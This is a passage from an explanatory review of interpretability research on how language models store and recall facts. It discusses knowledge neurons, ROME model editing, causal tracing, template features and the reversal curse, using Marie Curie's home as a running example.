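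The formula can also reveal facts that the model recalls but doesn't write. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2 percent of the time. The formula, applied to the state at the last mention of the subject ("England"), ranked it first 54 percent of the time. Similarly, a model given a false statement about where Curie lived may still recall Paris when it processes her name.

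Later studies disagree somewhat about how widely the formula applies. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained W and b on many more subjects and used them to predict the vector for the answer's token. Facts about people had the highest mean reciprocal rank, at 0.69, compared with 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. (A fact scores 1 if the right token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.) Facts about people may therefore be easier to read linearly than the earlier failures suggest. However, training can produce a formula that relies on information the model never uses, which is less of a risk when W is calculated from the model's own behaviour.

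The importance of each term in the formula may also depend on the relation. Hernandez and colleagues needed both terms, and got much worse results when they replaced W s + b with s + b. But *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that W s alone works nearly as well as the full formula for relations between forms of a word.

### Adding up weak evidence

In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation works like a search term that extracts the right attribute from the name. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the process is less precise. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, using a small set of facts they wrote by hand.

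Chughtai and colleagues calculated what each attention head and MLP layer adds to the score of each possible next word. Like Popovič and Färber, they divided each head's contribution according to the words it came from. They found four mechanisms at the last position:

- Subject heads draw mainly on the name and promote facts about it. Some do so whatever the question, so the model still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
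- Relation heads draw mainly on the relation words and promote many possible answers, such as a long list of countries. The list is nearly the same for every subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- The MLP layers promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

Each mechanism adds to the score of the correct answer, but most can't identify it alone. The table gives made-up scores for the prompt about Curie.

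| Possible next word | From "Marie Curie" | From "lived in the city of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Warsaw | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| London | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| radium | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The model would write "radium" from the name alone and "London" from the relation alone. "Paris" scores highest only when the contributions are added together. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a lead of 1 makes "Paris" about 2.7 times as likely as each of the others. If all the contributions were twice as large, it would be about 7.4 times as likely. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is why models can promote some wrong answers and still produce the right one.

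Their results change the earlier account in two ways. The relation words help promote the answer directly, as well as guiding what attention takes from the name. Attention also retrieves facts unrelated to the question. This may be one reason why no attention layer promoted the answer above every other word for almost a third of Geva and colleagues' prompts.

Adding works well when each relation has its own type of answer. Chughtai and colleagues looked closely at sports, countries and capitals, and few words could answer more than one of these. Birthplace and residence are harder to separate because both have cities as answers. If "was born in the city of" gave the same scores as "lived in the city of", the model in the table would output Paris as Curie's birthplace.

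Different scores for the two phrases would not solve this for everyone. Take a second person, who was born in Paris and lived in Warsaw. Let x be how much more Curie's name promotes Paris than Warsaw, and let y be the same difference for the second person's name. Let u be the difference that comes from "lived in" and v the difference that comes from "was born in". To get all four facts right, the model would need

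x + u > 0 (Curie lived in Paris)

x + v < 0 (Curie was born in Warsaw)

y + u < 0 (the second person lived in Warsaw)

y + v > 0 (the second person was born in Paris)

The first two lines require u to be larger than v, and the last two require it to be smaller, so no sum of separate contributions from the name and the relation can satisfy them all. The relation has to change what information the model takes from the name.

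Chughtai and colleagues found two ways the subject and relation could interact. The relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends to the name. Mixed heads also read from relation words that already contain information about the subject, so what they get from "lived in" can differ from person to person. Preliminary results suggest that even the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

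A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues partly attribute this to training on the first sentence, which strengthens the path from A to B but not the path from B to A. A model could therefore complete "Marie Curie lived in" correctly and still fail to name Curie when asked who lived at a particular address in Paris.

### Trying to read the lookup neuron by neuron

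These studies show where the attributes appear, but not how the early MLP layers get from the tokens "Marie" and "Curie" to Paris. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to answer this kind of question in full for a very simple case. They studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

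The researchers first narrowed down where the model recalls an athlete's sport. In layers 0 and 1, attention combines the parts of the athlete's name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this combination into a representation of the sport, which the researchers could read with a linear formula. This step depends only on the name, not on the text before it. Later, a few attention heads move the sport to the end of the prompt.

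The model has to combine the parts of a name before it can recall facts about the person, because different people's names share tokens. "Adam Smith" shares one word with "Adam Driver" and another with "Will Smith". The lookup then takes several layers, and later layers depend on what earlier ones have done. Nanda and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, in which individual neurons do the whole job in a single step, and showed that it was wrong. Under that explanation, one neuron might detect "Michael" together with "Jordan" and then write all the facts about him.

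The researchers next proposed that some layers scramble the name into a kind of code, which later layers look up. The evidence was mixed, and they concluded that the idea was false in its strongest form and at best part of the explanation.

Nanda and colleagues also explain why there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find between the name and the sport. If a model learns a general rule, its intermediate steps can correspond to parts of the rule. But no rule leads from the letters of an athlete's name to a sport, so the model has to memorise each case. The same is mostly true of "Marie Curie" and "Paris", although some names give hints about a country. They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table for whole names and studying its output.

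In a review about a year later, Neel Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and favoured other approaches. He still considered the work one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most.

Shone and Dunlap were more optimistic in their November 2026 study of neurons' outputs. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons formed several paths that a person could interpret.

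The two results may be compatible, because they concern different parts of the process. Nanda and colleagues studied why particular neurons respond to a name, while Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add once they are active. A neuron might push the model's state towards France whenever the model reads "Marie Curie", "Claude Monet" or "Dijon". Its effect would be easy to understand even if it came to respond to exactly those names by an accident of training.

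Having several paths would also explain why switching off one neuron often changes little, although the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found seem to be an exception.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Nanda mentioned the transcoder as one alternative. It is a network that learns to do the job of an MLP layer using sparse features. Lindsey and colleagues used a type of transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" in the prompt to the answer "Austin". The result is an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt in which the points are active features and the arrows show how much each feature contributed to the others.

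In this graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates the features for capitals described earlier, including the group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two paths promote "Austin". Because the graph is a hypothesis about the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

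The swap is good evidence that the model represents the place and the relation separately. The features for capitals don't store "Austin", since they also help produce "Sacramento" when the state changes. Arora and colleagues found a similar division among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. In the prompt about Curie, her name would correspond to Texas, and "lived in the city of" would correspond to "capital".

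The comparison is imperfect because the Dallas case is easier. Texas features could promote Austin, Houston and Dallas, while the capital features promote Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. "Austin" is the only word on both lists, so adding the scores is enough to select it. This method would not distinguish Curie's home from her birthplace, because Paris and Warsaw are both cities connected with her.

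### Selecting what to fetch

A template feature for "person lived in place" could help with this choice, although it can't supply "Paris" by itself. In Hernandez and colleagues' formula, its direct effect can be part of b, which is the same for all subjects, but not of W s, which depends on the subject.

A template feature could still affect W s indirectly, through attention. How strongly a head attends to "Curie" depends on the state at the current word as well as the state at "Curie". A template feature that changes the state at "of" can therefore make one head attend more to the name and another attend less.

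Suppose one head retrieves where a person lived and another retrieves where they were born. At full strength, the first would add 3 to the score for "Paris" when it reads "Curie", and the second would add 3 to the score for "Warsaw". The template feature sets the first head's strength to 0.9 and the second's to 0.1. A feature for "was born in" swaps these two strengths.

| Prompt | Paris | Warsaw |
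|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie lived in the city of | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Marie Curie was born in the city of | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |

This also works for the person who was born in Paris and lived in Warsaw. The heads would fetch the opposite cities, and the template feature could stay the same. Nobody seems to have looked for separate heads for homes and birthplaces, so the example shows only that a template feature could make the selection. A model could also do this with many relation neurons, like those Liu and colleagues found for other relations, or by moving information about Curie onto the words "lived in".

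A feature that responds only at "Paris" is too late to select the city, but the GPT-2 features that probably respond at "in" after "live" are in the right position. They are in layers 5 to 7 of 12, so several later attention layers could still use their output. The tokens they promote don't show whether they help select the city, because those tokens don't reflect any effect the features have on attention.

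An experiment could separate the two effects. A researcher would give the model the prompt "Marie Curie lived in the city of", switch off the candidate feature and measure how the scores for "Paris", "Warsaw" and "radium" change. If the feature only promotes cities, "Paris" and "Warsaw" should fall by about the same amount relative to "radium". If it selects which fact to fetch, "Paris" should also fall relative to "Warsaw". The test would need many people, including some who moved from Paris to Warsaw, because a feature that only promotes "Paris" would give the same result for Curie.

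## Do template features store facts or only patterns of text?

A unit can help a model retrieve the fact that Marie Curie lived in Paris without containing any information about Curie or Paris. Whether the unit stores that fact depends on what we count as storing. Four requirements seem reasonable, and the table applies them to this example.

| Test | A unit that stores this fact | A template feature for "person lived in place" |
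|---|---|---|
| One fact | Switching it off makes the model worse at recalling Curie's home, but not Victor Hugo's home or Curie's profession. | Its effects are much the same for everyone. |
| Any wording | It also matters after "Marie Curie made her home in". | It may respond only to "lived in". |
| Consequences | Changing its output from Paris to Tokyo also changes the answer to "In which country did Marie Curie live?" from France to Japan. | Its output contains no particular city to change. |
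| True and false | It distinguishes "Marie Curie lived in Paris" from "Marie Curie lived in Tokyo". | It is equally active on both. |

By definition, a template feature fails the one-fact test and the true-and-false test. It can still appear to store facts under easier tests, and several well-known studies of where models store facts used tests that a template feature could pass.

The true-and-false test is the easiest to get wrong. A unit that responds more to Paris than to Tokyo would pass it without any information about Curie, so the researcher also needs sentences about someone who lived in Tokyo, such as the film director Akira Kurosawa. The unit might also respond to names that often appear together, like Curie and Paris. "Marie Curie never lived in Tokyo" helps test for this, because it is true even though the two names rarely appear together.

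A unit that acts at "Curie" or "in" does so before the true and false sentences differ, so the test is whether it raises the probability of "Paris" more than that of "Tokyo".

### Memories for patterns

The idea that MLP layers store facts owes a lot to a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, which described these layers as key-value memories. In their terms, a neuron's read vector is a key and its write vector is a value. An earlier type of network with an explicit memory combined its values in almost the same way, but made the activations add up to 1. The comparison is still common. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, gives "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer.

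However, Geva and colleagues found patterns of text in these memories. Their annotators saw at least one pattern in the top examples of every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more were topics, such as television shows. None of the examples they list is a fact about one person or thing. But they sampled only 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons, so they could easily have missed a rare kind of neuron.

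They also found that neurons act in large groups. Between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical text. In at least 68 percent of texts, the word that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top word of any of its neurons. So a layer could promote "Paris" after "Marie Curie lived in" even if "Paris" was not the top word of any neuron in it.

### The search for knowledge neurons

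Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went a step further and looked for neurons that express particular facts. They used a version of BERT with 36,864 MLP neurons and gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they calculated a score at the blank:

score = a × (average of ∂P/∂w as w goes from 0 to a)

Here P is the probability of the right answer, w is the neuron's activation, and a is the normal value of w in this sentence. The derivative ∂P/∂w measures how much the probability changes when the activation changes slightly. Averaging it over 20 steps and multiplying by a gives the total change. Because the other neurons stay fixed in this formula, the score is the probability with the neuron minus the probability without it. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.25 with the neuron off, the score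 is 0.15.

A neuron that responds only to the words "The capital of" could also get a high score. To remove such neurons, the researchers used several wordings of each fact, nearly nine on average. For each wording they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those that most of the wordings shared. They adjusted the cut-off until two to five neurons remained per fact.

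The next table applies this filter to four made-up neurons for Curie's home.

| The neuron responds to ... | Marie Curie lived in ___ | Marie Curie made her home in ___ | Marie Curie was a resident of ___ | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the phrase "lived in" | high score | low | low | no |
| residence in any wording | high | high | high | yes |
| Marie Curie | high | high | high | yes |
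| Marie Curie's home | high | high | high | yes |

The filter removes neurons that depend on one wording, but it can't remove neurons for the relation, because every wording expresses the same relation. The results suggest that some of the knowledge neurons were for the relation. Each fact had an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

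Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Changing neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect (setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.5 percent). These are relative changes, so a 29 percent drop would take a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28, and the right answer might well remain the most likely one.

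The researchers also collected sentences from the web. The neurons for the fact that the footballer Cao Yunding was born in Shanghai were most active on sentences that give his birthplace, with activations of 3.58 and 2.73. Their activations were slightly negative on sentences about him playing for Shanghai Shenhua, which contain both his name and the city's. The neurons therefore respond to more than the two names appearing together. But neurons that respond to any statement of a birthplace would give the same result, and only sentences about other people's birthplaces could rule that out.

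Two attempts at changing the model support different answers. In one, Dai, Dong and colleagues tried to replace one answer with another by subtracting the old answer's vector from the write vectors of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. They first excluded neurons shared by a tenth or more of the facts with the same relation. The new answer ranked first in 34 percent of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. This is some evidence that some neurons are specific to a fact, although it shows only that the neurons are active where a new answer can be inserted.

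In the other experiment, they erased whole relations by setting the write vectors of just 20 neurons to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model seems to be choosing among. When they erased the relation for where people worked, its perplexity rose from 58 to 140, while perplexity for other relations rose by 10 percent. Perplexity for birthplaces doubled, but it started at 1,450, so the model was already poor at predicting them. Because so few neurons affect a whole relation, they look much more like relation neurons than like separate stores for each person's city.

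### Grammar neurons found by the same method

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar, using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where the word before the noun has to agree with it in number. They found one neuron in BERT for singular words and another for plural ones. The search returned the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and for none of the singular pairs.

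Switching off the plural neuron made "two", "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns, although the search for the neuron had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than the rule of grammar.

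They also found that these neurons were in the same upper layers as the knowledge neurons, and that switching them off rarely changed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form. At most 5.2 percent of choices became wrong. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.7 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. In their view, MLP neurons contain "token expression patterns", which influence the next word but do not amount to knowledge.

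Finding grammar with the same method doesn't show that the method fails to find facts, since a model could store both in the same way. If a fact is spread over many neurons, switching off four of them should rarely change the answer. Liu and colleagues' relation neurons also seemed to compensate for each other. The low numbers are therefore evidence against the idea that two to five neurons contain a fact, but not against storage in the layer as a whole.

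The example of "scattered" is more damaging, because the same problem could affect facts. A neuron that promotes "Paris" after "Marie Curie" might do so only because the two often occur together. It would then also promote "Paris" after "Marie Curie was born in", where the answer is "Warsaw". The paraphrases wouldn't reveal this, since they all express the same relation.

### A stricter search in a larger model

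Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the search to Llama-2-7B. They turned each question into a multiple-choice one, so that the model had to produce only a letter, and multiplied each neuron's score by

log (number of questions / (number of questions that select this neuron + 1))

This penalises neurons that come up for many questions. One of their datasets has 600 questions in six languages about five relations, including birthplace and company headquarters. If the relations were equally common, a neuron for birthplaces in every language would come up for 120 questions and get a weight of log(600/121), or 1.6. A neuron for a single person's birthplace would get log(600/2), or 5.7. The method therefore favours neurons for single facts, although a relation neuron with a high enough score could still be selected.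 The researchers also removed neurons that came up for more than 30 percent of the questions. Some of these promoted punctuation or the letters of the answer options.

The remaining neurons, an average of 12 to 17 per question, were much more selective than those found by an adapted version of the older method. Switching them off changed the probability of the right answer 36 times as much for the question itself as for unrelated questions, compared with 1.8 times for the older method. But switching them off reversed only 24.8 percent of the model's predictions, and doubling their activations reversed 16.6 percent.

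The multiple-choice format also makes the result harder to apply to recall. If "Paris" is among the options, the model only has to recognise it, and the neurons might help match Curie to a city already in the text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) has since extended the search to models that handle images as well as text.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

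A fact could also be stored in a layer but not in any one neuron. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method based on this idea, to test where GPT models store facts.

They first looked for the internal states that matter most for recall, using a method they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL normally on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one internal state to its normal value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP layers contributed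 much more than attention.

ROME then changes the matrix W that contains all the write vectors of one MLP layer. Let k be the list of activations of all the layer's neurons at the last token of a name, so that the layer's output there is W k. To move Curie to Tokyo, the method takes these steps:

1. Average k over many texts that end in "Marie Curie". Call the result k_Curie.
2. Search for an output vector v_new that makes the model continue "Marie Curie lived in the city of" with "Tokyo", while changing its predictions after "Marie Curie is a" as little as possible.
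3. Change W so that it gives v_new for Curie and nearly its old output for everyone else.

For any name with activations k, the new output is

W_new k = W k + s × (v_new − W k_Curie)

s measures how similar k is to k_Curie, adjusted for which activations commonly occur together in ordinary text. The change applies in full to Curie, whose s is 1, and at a tenth of its strength to someone whose s is 0.1. An edit can therefore be specific to one person even though each neuron involved also responds to many other names.

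Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. "Neighbours" are other subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay the same. For example, an edit that changes Curie's home to Tokyo should not change Victor Hugo's.

| Method | New answer more likely than the old one | Same, in other wordings | Old answer still more likely for neighbours |
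|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME does well on the one-fact test and the wording test. Editing knowledge neurons barely changes anything, which supports Niu and colleagues' doubts about them. But these scores compare only two possible answers, so a success doesn't mean the model would write the new answer.

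There is also some evidence on whether an edit carries over to the consequences of the new fact. After an edit to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician" and that he invented the first vaccine. It did not start describing Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a doctor. But the evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that edited models correctly answered only about half of the questions that depend on the new fact, compared with about 90 percent of simple rewordings. In one example, the edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, and the model should then say he studied in Boston instead of Dublin.

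Niu and colleagues added two stricter tests. After an edit that made a lawyer the person to see for a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". ROME scored much lower on both tests than on the edited sentence itself.

The toothache example is a fair objection, since someone who had learned the new fact would apply it to a synonym. The Rome example is weaker, because the edit doesn't concern Italy, and Rome could in principle be the capital of both countries. Such a test would hardly work for residence. Millions of people have lived in Tokyo, so there is no reason to expect a model that had learned Curie was one of them to name her when asked who lived there.

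### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME can make a model place Curie in Tokyo instead of Paris by changing layer 17, but that may not mean layer 17 stored Paris. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. The paper used causal tracing to measure how important each layer was for each fact, then edited the fact at different layers. If an edit replaces a stored fact, it should work best at the layers that tracing identifies as most important for that fact.

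Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

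One reason is that ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was hardly more useful for other editing methods, or when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. It explained at most an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, and that many layers could store a fact even if only some do. They conclude that causal tracing and editing address different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' finding that misleading patches have equivalent changes to the weights offers a more detailed explanation of the same thing. For template features, this means that changing a unit's write vector until the model outputs "Tokyo" would not show that the unit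 had contained "Paris".

### Cities that a model memorises but can't report

Nobody knows exactly which sentences about Curie a finished model was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography gives a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the city where the person worked. The birth city and the work city are close to residence. For example, one biography says that Anya Briar Forger "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" and that she "was employed in Menlo Park, CA".

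The researchers then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on questions about the other half, for whom the training data had included only biographies. The table shows the average accuracy over the six kinds of question for models with the GPT-2 design.

| Biographies in training | Accuracy on the new questions |
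|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, in different wordings | 41% |
| Five per person, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, in different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99 percent of the time as it read the biography. It had memorised the cities, but it could answer almost none of the questions about them. Most of its right answers were about the date of birth, which always came straight after the name. A larger model that saw every biography 1,350 times did no better.

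To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's final state at different points in the biography. If the model connects the birth city with the person, a classifier should be able to predict the city as soon as the name appears. For the model trained on one biography per person, the birth city classifier was 5.9 percent accurate just before the date of birth and 100 percent accurate just before the city itself. Always guessing the most common city would have been 2.5 percent accurate. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was 100 percent accurate from the start.

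The first model seems to have learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 spent her early years in Princeton". That is enough to recite the biography, but a question that gives only a name doesn't contain the date. Similarly, the work city depended entirely on the employer in these data, so a model could connect Menlo Park with Meta instead of with Anya.

Both models store the cities by a loose standard, because both can produce them, but only the second passes the wording test. A template feature for "[person] was employed in [place]" could be equally active in both models, though Allen-Zhu and Li did not look for one. Finding such a feature would therefore not show whether a model could answer a question about where Anya worked.

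The researchers found two other ways to make the facts usable. When they mixed the questions into training from the beginning, accuracy reached 86.6 percent even with one biography per person. When they varied the biographies of only some people, whom they call celebrities, the model also became much better at answering questions about everyone else. Marie Curie is a celebrity in this sense, with thousands of differently worded biographies, so where she lived is probably among the facts that models can use most easily. Varied biographies of people like her may also teach a model how to link a city to an obscure person's name.

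*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a follow-up that adapts the same data, also treats varied text as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorisation. But the results may not apply to BERT, the model in which Dai, Dong and colleagues found their neurons. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained BERT-type models, which failed on most facts longer than one word, even when trained on varied biographies.

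### Facts that work in one direction

You can use a database row containing Marie Curie, lived-in and Paris to answer both "Where did Marie Curie live?" and "Who lived in Paris?" Language models often learn a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact 30 ways but always kept the name and description in the same order.

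| Order in training | Accuracy on questions in the same order | Accuracy on questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset. So it had not learned the reverse fact even weakly. Rewording didn't help. This suggests that varied wording helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment because it tied each fact to the name, and the questions also started from the name.

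A similar effect appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This comparison is less controlled because no one outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

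The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If the prompt includes "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model can easily identify who directed it. A template feature works on information in the text, not on what the weights contain. It could be active on every statement about where someone lived and help the model use those statements in both directions, even if the model could recall facts learned in training in only one direction.

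ROME's edits work in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits. Facts that a model learned in the usual way often have the same limitation (the reversal curse), so one-way edits don't show that ROME changes only wording. A test that required both directions would rule out much of what these models learn.

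The limitation depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on a reversed task for GLM and 0 percent for Llama, which has a different training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are from 2023, and newer models may do better.

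### Store, pattern detector or access point?

These experiments support the idea that MLP layers store facts, in the limited sense that a name at the input leads to the right attributes at the output, but they give little support to the idea that one unit stores one fact. ROME, the most successful of the editing methods, uses the activations of a whole layer. The searches for small sets of neurons found effects on the right answer, but these were usually too small to change it.

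A template feature is even less likely than a knowledge neuron to store facts, since it would respond to "Marie Curie lived in Tokyo" in the same way as to a true statement of where she lived. It fits the description of a pattern detector well. Like Geva and colleagues' neurons, it responds to a pattern and makes certain words more likely. Such a detector is not trivial if it recognises residence in many wordings.

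The remaining possibility is that a template feature is an access point, a unit that helps the model reach facts stored elsewhere. Yona and colleagues' entity cells seem to do this for names, and a template feature might do it for a relation. The closest evidence comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues, who removed 20 neurons for each relation and affected many people's cities at once. But the resulting increase in perplexity can't show whether those neurons helped select the right city or only promoted place names.

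Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies would allow a better test. A researcher could train one model on a single biography per person and another on five varied ones, then look for a feature for "[person] was employed in [place]" in each. Both models would recite the biographies correctly, but only the second could answer questions about them. If switching off the feature in the second model made it confuse the cities where people worked with the cities where they were born, the feature would be an access point. If the model's answers stayed the same and it only got worse at processing new biographies, the feature would be a pattern detector.
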